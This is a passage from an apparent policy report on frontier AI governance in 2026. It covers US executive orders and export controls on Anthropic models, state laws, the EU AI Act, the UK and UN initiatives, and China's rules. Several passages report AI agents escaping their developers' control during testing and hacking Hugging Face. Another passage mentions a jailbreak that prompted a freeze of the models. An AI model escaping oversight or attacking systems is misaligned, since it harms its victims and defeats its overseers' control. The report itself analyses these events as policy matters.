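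He signed a version on 2 June, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies must develop a classified way to measure how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to pick those partners.

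The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing models, because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The order's test covers hacking ability, but not biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control.

Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers only closed models and that developers were told to submit them when nearly ready for launch. It therefore leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. During the review, the developer's own staff would have limited access to the model. This could restrict internal use, which most proposals had neglected,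 but only for models that are almost finished.

### How the government froze Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power when it applied export controls to two finished AI models. Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In AI, the US government mainly uses them to keep advanced chips from China, although it has licensed some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors.

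Its letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

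The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said officials had described it only verbally, and that it amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but the government did not publish a competing one.

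The legal basis was new as well. Commerce relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never treated a model as controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

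On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, according to Mint's *'We'll begin restoring access tomorrow'*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. These duties are sensible, but the government obtained them privately from one company while that company's best products were off the market.

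On the same day as the partial reprieve, the government asked OpenAI to begin releasing GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners whose names the company had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, according to Fortune (2026). But the company had just seen what could happen to a competitor. OpenAI said the arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

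### Why companies wanted fixed rules

The freeze lasted 18 days, less than the 30-day review that developers can volunteer for, but companies objected mainly to the uncertainty. Developers can plan a launch around a 30-day review. Anthropic lost a product that hundreds of millions of people could already use, and it could not have prepared because no published rule defined how serious a jailbreak had to be to trigger a freeze. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

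Unwritten rules also make it hard to tell whether a decision was made for security or political reasons. In January 2026 the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million deal with Anthropic after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Mint. There is no evidence that this dispute caused the June order, but a published standard and a right of appeal would have made it easier to dismiss the suspicion that it did.

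Sam Altman supported extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Politico that there was a "real need for a formal process". PYMNTS' summary of the interviews adds that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them too. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) gave a name to this arrangement, in which policy shapes the industry without written rules.

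Five Democratic senators argued in August that this unpredictability would drive customers to Chinese models, and asked the administration to name its standards, its legal authority and the remedies open to companies (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that price and the freedom to adapt open models mattered more, though he agreed that the American approach made things worse. China might also withhold its best models from foreigners, he said, so customers who want certainty may not find it in either country.

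Improvised control does have the advantage of speed. If the jailbreak had been dangerous, an order that took effect within hours would have been more useful than a hearing a month later. But a law can also allow emergency orders, as long as it requires the government to justify them soon afterwards.

### Treaties and executive agreements

The US Constitution makes treaties unusually hard to join. A president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block a treaty even when all 100 vote. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Even with Senate consent, a treaty may not bind companies, because many treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

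Presidents usually avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by making executive agreements, which also bind the United States under international law. Some rest on a law that both houses pass by ordinary majorities, as with many trade deals, and these can change what companies must do. Others rest on the president's own powers. These agreements are quick to make but generally cannot create new fines for AI developers.

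Executive agreements are also easy to leave. President Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, and Trump has since pulled out twice. A Senate vote does not guarantee that the country will stay in an agreement, since Trump also left a ratified nuclear missile treaty with Russia in 2019. Other governments negotiating with the United States about AI therefore have to consider whether the next president will keep an agreement.

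None of this explains the 2026 refusal, because Trump could make an executive agreement on testing or incident reports without asking the Senate and has chosen not to. The two-thirds rule would matter much more to a successor who wanted a treaty.

### State laws and the fight over preemption

Kratsios told the UN that elected representatives should write the rules. In the United States, most of the representatives who have written rules for frontier models are state legislators. California's SB 53 has become a de facto national standard, according to JD Supra. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar.

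| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same kind of large developer |
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Must report | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Serious incidents within 72 hours |
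| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, and the RAISE Act creates an office to oversee developers. Neither law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model. The fines are tiny for a company with Anthropic's revenue, so the laws work mainly by making information public.

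The Trump administration wants a federal rule that overrides state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to ML Strategies (2026). The order also threatened grant funding for states with "cumbersome" AI rules, Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026) reports. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 earlier that year against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

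Lawsuits have worked better. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, which targeted discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against the state. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and legislators began replacing the law with a narrower one, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). The result is little evidence of how SB 53 would fare in court, because that law regulates a different subject.

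Supporters of preemption argue that one set of rules would cost companies less, while critics fear that it would replace stronger protections with weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*. At a House hearing in September 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute described two forms of preemption, a general moratorium on state AI rules and a narrower override for subjects such as frontier models (Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025)). The narrower version is easier to defend, since a model's ability to hack is the same in every state. Khan's worry about a gap before any federal system is working applies to both versions.

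### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will then chair the committees and have subpoena power, so the House Democrats who could only ask for hearings with AI chief executives in August will be able to call those hearings. Lawyers had predicted in *TMT Companies Should Prepare for Post-Midterm Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) that technology companies would be among the main targets.

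The elections matter much less for legislation. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. A Democratic Senate cannot start a treaty either, because only the president can negotiate and ratify one. Any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends in early January also lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

Several bills could return, most importantly the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal to put federal oversight of frontier AI under civilian control. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, told Nolan that this oversight belongs in an agency that people can see and question, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". A House Republican has proposed that developers report serious incidents, according to PYMNTS. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that members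 of both parties were drafting safety proposals after the summer's hacks.

Some Democrats want Congress to go much further. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on it to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said that this could not wait until 2027, according to VOA. A pause would give safety researchers more time, but an American law alone would not stop Chinese developers. Such a law would also need the signature of a president who has promised not to stifle the technology.

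The best case for doing neither comes from people who want restraint from every government, including Trump's. Thierer called the secret framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy. The old objection that regulators lack the information they need also applies to Congress. Restrictions can also hurt defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. Existing law already covers a good deal, since the June order tells prosecutors to prioritize cases of people using AI to break into computers.

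That last argument has a serious gap. Federal hacking law generally requires that a person broke in knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors can charge a criminal who uses a model to break in, but they have a much weaker case when the model gets out of control by itself.

A national standard has the best chance of passing because it would give companies predictable rules, Republicans a single national set of rules, and Democrats penalties that the White House accord lacks. The dispute over state laws could still block it. If Congress passes a standard, American negotiators could offer it to other governments as a model, and a president who wanted an international agreement would need fewer new powers to carry it out.

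## What do the European Union and other governments want?

The European Union already has a binding law on frontier models, while Congress has not yet passed one. It wants to enforce that law without losing access to American technology, and it also wants competitive models of its own. Most other governments have neither such a law nor a large AI industry. In the autumn of 2026, dozens of them asked for shared tests, incident reports and perhaps an international institution, while poorer countries also asked for computing power.

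### How the AI Act treats general-purpose models

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI. It bans a few and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. General-purpose models do not fit that scheme because the same model can sort applications or write malware, so their developers have separate rules. These developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material they trained on, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Open-weight developers are exempt from most of the documentation requirements unless their model poses a "systemic risk".

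The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach that total in about 12 days. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk or change the threshold. California's threshold is ten times as high, so the European rules cover more models.

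Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and reduce the dangers they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of dangers covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Amodei's June plan left out the last two but included automated AI research, which is not on the Commission's list.

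The largest possible fine for breaking these rules is 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a yearly revenue of $44 billion, the rate Anthropic had reached by May 2026, that would be about $1.3 billion. The Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw a model from the European market, as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The Act states these duties in general terms. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into specific steps, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed all of it, according to Tech Policy Press, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign,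 but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### What Europe postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The resulting amendment, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

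| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine them | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
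| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay mostly helps companies that use AI in sensitive decisions and does almost nothing for frontier developers. It also gives national governments time to catch up. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for their regulators.

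### The first enforcement case

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, four weeks after its powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

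In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which had taken place in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she confirmed that the companies had filed reports but said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is a problem for any system that relies on companies to report incidents.

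The European Commission received answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November. It plans to open formal investigations in December, or in January if they are delayed, according to a Bloomberg report cited in KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission has not fined either company.

The case depends on whether the Act covered the escaped agents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers conclude that the agents were outside its scope. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

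Article 55 partly supports the Commission because it requires developers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before release, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face hack was never on sale. The official gave that hack as an example, but Hugging Face is a New York company, so the Commission would still have to show an effect on the European market. If the Commission won, Europe would gain some authority over tests of unreleased models abroad, but only after an agent had escaped.

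### Testing the Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set rules for the world without negotiating them. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and if making one product is cheaper than making two, it follows them everywhere. Microsoft did this in 2018, when it extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide. Other governments may then copy the law, since their companies already comply with it.

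Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market must be large, the rules strict and the regulator able to enforce them. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving, and splitting the product into regional versions must be impractical or expensive. Frontier AI meets the conditions on market size, strictness and moving fairly well, but the conditions on enforcement and regional versions are less certain.

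A developer trains a model once and tests it for dangerous abilities before its first release anywhere, so a European duty to test for biological risks protects Americans too. Labels, copyright rules and launch dates are easier to vary by region. A company can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a version of its Llama model that could process images. The EU evaluation unit that helps enforce these rules started with 36 people. A panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, supports it, but a developer can put far more engineers on a single case.

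The best evidence that European law changes what companies do worldwide is that the largest American developers, apart from Meta, signed the safety chapter. But they had already promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so their signatures don't show that the law changed what they did. A better test would be a practice that companies adopted worldwide only because the Act required it. The training-data summary is the obvious candidate, but a year after that duty began, more than 30 companies had not published one even for Europe.

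American states did not simply copy the EU's rules. California's SB 53, for example, leaves out the EU's copyright rules and its regulator's power to withdraw a model. Developers already follow SB 53 across the United States, so the EU's rules now matter mainly where they go further than it does.

### Why the effect has been weak

American pressure makes enforcing the rules riskier for the EU. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Tech Policy Press reported. A maximum fine on Anthropic under the AI Act could be larger. The organisations that wrote to the Commission before August, asking it to use its powers early, argued that the system would lose credibility without penalties. They have a point, because developers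 will judge the law by its first case.

Europe also depends on the companies it regulates. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). If the Commission ordered an American model off the market, European hospitals and software firms would lose it too, which makes such a threat less believable. The freeze on Fable and Mythos in June 2026 showed Europeans that Washington could also cut them off. Two days later the European AI Forum, an industry body, published *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), which demanded an emergency summit and complained that Europe had relied on American providers and hoped it would be fine.

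European governments therefore want an AI industry of their own, and this has made them more cautious about regulation. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. By then, the EU had built or planned more than €20 billion worth of AI computing centres, which it calls AI Factories and "gigafactories", according to the Paris Peace Forum. France, Germany and the Commission have also planned a non-profit laboratory, the Frontier AI Initiative, to develop more reliable models, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative*.

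Safety rules and industrial policy need not conflict. The duties for models with systemic risk apply to very few European companies, so relaxing them would mainly help American and Chinese developers. The Omnibus is consistent with this reasoning, since it eased requirements for the many European firms that use AI but did not change the rules for frontier models.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

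President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met on AI. The one-page text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies for transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

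Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison overstates the text, which mentions neither inspectors nor a power to stop anyone. The text also leaves the thresholds undefined. It calls for companies to do mandatory testing, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and the governments that signed did not promise to do so.

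Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call at first, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. By November, 32 states supported the call, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

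The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that Europe and the United States could use existing law, including laws against hacking, and threaten executives with prison. The argument is strong for Europe, where the Commission has powers it has barely used. It is weaker for American hacking law, which generally requires that a person intended the break-in. Governments can also enforce the AI Act while they negotiate an institution.

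### Britain's G20 plan

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, plans to make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies. At the UN on 22 September 2026, he promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He presented Britain as an "honest broker" and took as his model the small working groups that the G20 set up during the 2008 financial crisis, which agreed on principles for each country to apply itself (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026).

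On 30 November Burnham gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He proposed four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- people can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
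- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, will publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Florida in December. The leaders would agree a compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The institute told Burnham that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about this. If the danger is as close as Burnham says, a summit a year away is late, and he has acknowledged that the work cannot wait until then.

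Britain's main asset is the institute, which has voluntary agreements that give it access to leading models before release. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, thinks this puts Britain in a good position to lead on regulation, and told the BBC that the US government views Britain and the EU very differently (Geo News, 2026). But Britain has no binding law on frontier models. Its AI minister has said only that it would consider one if the voluntary system proved insufficient, so Burnham is asking other governments for commitments that he has not yet imposed on developers at home.

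The G20 is also a difficult place for this plan. Shortly before the Call for Control, all its members endorsed an American text, the Carolina Principles, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The non-binding principles advise governments to regulate AI sector by sector and to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it. Germany, Canada and Australia endorsed this advice and, within weeks, signed a call to explore an international AI regulator. Their signatures on either text are weak evidence of what they would accept in a treaty.

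The G20's position also depends a good deal on which country hosts. In 2025, under South Africa, the G20 declaration linked AI to development and shared benefits. The United States stayed away from that summit and did not join the declaration, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* recounts. Burnham could probably also get a declaration without the United States, but it would then leave out the country where most frontier developers are based.

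### France and market access

France used its influence at the Security Council to bring Altman and Amodei before the members in September. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Council that governments must regulate AI as they once regulated the atom, according to AsiaOne. The meeting produced no binding decision, and any resolution would have needed US consent.

President Macron later suggested a way around that veto. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that, in a video message to a summit in Barbados, he argued that accepting the principles of November's Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets. This would work like the Brussels effect, but with many governments setting the condition. It would turn a voluntary text into something close to a binding rule, so companies that signed it as a statement of good intentions might object.

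### Bridgetown and the Global South

The UN and Barbados held an AI safety summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends in December, asked member states to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would cover common approaches to testing, minimum transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

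Guterres wants a framework that makes national systems compatible, not a treaty. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, describes it as a structure that countries could use to build their own systems. The one-year deadline is more realistic for such a framework than for a treaty, but Guterres will have to leave the work to his successor. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* (2026) found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to anything.

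Small states at the summit worried about what happens when someone else's AI fails on their territory. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that buyers should be able to shut off what they had bought. She wants this to be a condition of sale. The capacity to respond to incidents is the more immediate problem. Rich countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited.

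Many developing countries are at least as worried about missing the benefits of AI as about its risks. The International Monetary Fund estimated in July that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Guterres said that a third of humanity is still offline and that poor countries get a "trickle" of AI investment (Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026)).

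Participants in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres wants a fund for AI skills and equipment that starts with about $3 billion, less than 4% of what Anthropic raised in its share listing, but the summit's declaration names no donors.

Access is also a safety issue because of language. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that models perform worse, and may be less safe, in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model could therefore pass a safety test in English and still be dangerous in Kinshasa or Bridgetown. Local testers could find such problems, which gives wealthy governments a better reason than generosity alone to pay for regional computing centres.

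### What a group without the United States and China could do

A shared system for reporting incidents would be the quickest to achieve. Governments could require reports from every developer that sells in their markets and share them with each other without US approval. This would help the Commission, which has learned of some incidents from newspapers. Britain has offered its institute's expertise to other countries, so those without laboratories could use common tests. But the institute sees unreleased models only because their developers allow it, and American companies might be slower to do so if their government objected.

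Conditions on sales would be a stronger tool. A developer can easily do without customers in Barbados, but not without customers in Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia together. Joint action would also make it harder for Trump to punish any one of them. But as with the EU acting alone, a ban would hurt the countries imposing it unless they had other models to use.

According to a memo published by Uppsala University (2026), medium-sized economies can depend on foreign models or limit their use and fall behind, and neither option is attractive. The memo recommends that "bridge powers" instead pool their chips, energy, talent and data to build their own models. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing capacity within these countries' reach is probably enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up would take much more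 investment. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

The talent figure makes the plan look more feasible than it is, because it includes people who have built careers in California and may not want to leave. The computing shares are less encouraging. If the United States and China have 90% of capacity, everyone else has about 10%, spread across many countries and already partly in use. Another frontier project could also make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster rises with the number of hostile teams. A multinational laboratory would add less to the danger if it published its safety methods and did not try to win the race.

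The Netherlands has a different kind of influence, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A coalition could, in principle, sell these chips only for data centres that accept inspection. But the United States already presses the Dutch to restrict sales to China, and a new American measure on chips has met opposition in the Netherlands, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). ASML also relies on American components, so the Dutch could not easily use its machines as leverage against the United States.

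## What does China want, and what has it agreed with the United States?

China is the only country besides the United States with several developers near the frontier. It joined neither the Finnish and Norwegian call nor the Paris Call in the autumn of 2026. Its own programme would give the United Nations and developing countries more influence over AI. China and the United States have agreed in writing only that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two governments will talk about AI and open a channel for incidents.

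### Beijing's programme

Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, proposed five principles for AI at the Security Council's first meeting on the subject in July 2023, according to China Daily (2023). That October, President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short declaration. In it, China promised to respect other countries' sovereignty and called for testing AI systems based on their level of risk and for keeping AI under human control. China also opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries, and supported talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

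The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own action plan. The Chinese plan has 13 points, including computing infrastructure, shared standards, open-source communities and risk testing. Neither Chinese document is binding, even on China, and neither sets a threshold for dangerous models.

China's most concrete proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it first suggested in the same month (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China became the first to approve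 the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

Russia accepted the agreement by a government decree that took effect on 26 November. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives the same date for when the whole agreement took effect, but that date may apply only to Russia's acceptance.

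According to the same site, WAICO will help members share experience and technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine. The agreement is a treaty, like the Council of Europe convention, but accounts of it mention no duties for developers, inspections or penalties, so WAICO is closer to a forum with a permanent office than to a regulator.

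### The UN, sovereignty and access

Fu Cong, Zhang's successor, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China had also welcomed the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue when they began, in deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu's *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025).

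China has practical reasons to prefer the UN. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, and China can veto any Security Council resolution, whereas it is not a member of the G7. Founding WAICO as a separate organisation in Shanghai fits this preference less well. But Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

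Chinese officials use "sovereignty" to mean that each country chooses its own AI products and rules without pressure from abroad. Kratsios made a similar appeal for the United States in September, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). Both governments would therefore be uneasy about foreign inspectors in their developers' offices. Of the two, only China supports discussing a global institution.

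China offers developing countries training and technology. In Shanghai on 17 July, Xi announced 5,000 training and seminar places and said China would work with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Arab League, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). This responds to a demand that poorer countries repeated in Bridgetown in November, though 5,000 places are few for several continents. The offer also creates customers for Chinese companies, much as the American AI Exports Program does for American ones.

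Open-source models are part of the same offer, because a government or start-up abroad can run them without anyone's permission. Global Times' *China calls for preventing AI from becoming ‘a game’* reports that Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science, claimed China's open-source community had gathered 170,000 models and served 20 million developers worldwide. These figures measure activity more than quality. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to defend itself in July is better evidence that open models are useful. But China also wants countries to be able to respond to AI emergencies, which is harder when nobody can recall a dangerous open model.

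### What China regulates at home

China had binding rules on AI before the EU passed its AI Act. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, enforces the main ones.

| Rule | In force since | What a company must do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | March 2022 | Register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion | Manipulation of users and opinion |
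| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering such a service to the public | Illegal or politically sensitive content, misuse of data |
| Content labelling | September 2025 | Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data | Deception and fraud |

By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 generative AI services. A 2024 technical standard gives a good idea of what the security assessment measures. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90% acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

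The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of privacy. It also mentions biological weapons, malware and models that copy themselves as dangers to watch, but includes no tests for them.

The generative AI measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. If an unreleased Chinese model escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, these measures would not apply, although China's cybersecurity law might. A voluntary safety framework, which Chinese standards officials updated in September 2025, covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction.

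Unlike the United States, China requires public AI services to pass an official check before launch. Adding questions about hacking or biology to that check would be much easier than creating one from scratch. Extending it to models that companies use only internally would be a harder change.

Chinese security officials also worry about threats to the state. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten political, institutional and ideological security, as well as critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). This concern partly overlaps with the fears of American developers, because an AI that nobody controls could also attack infrastructure.

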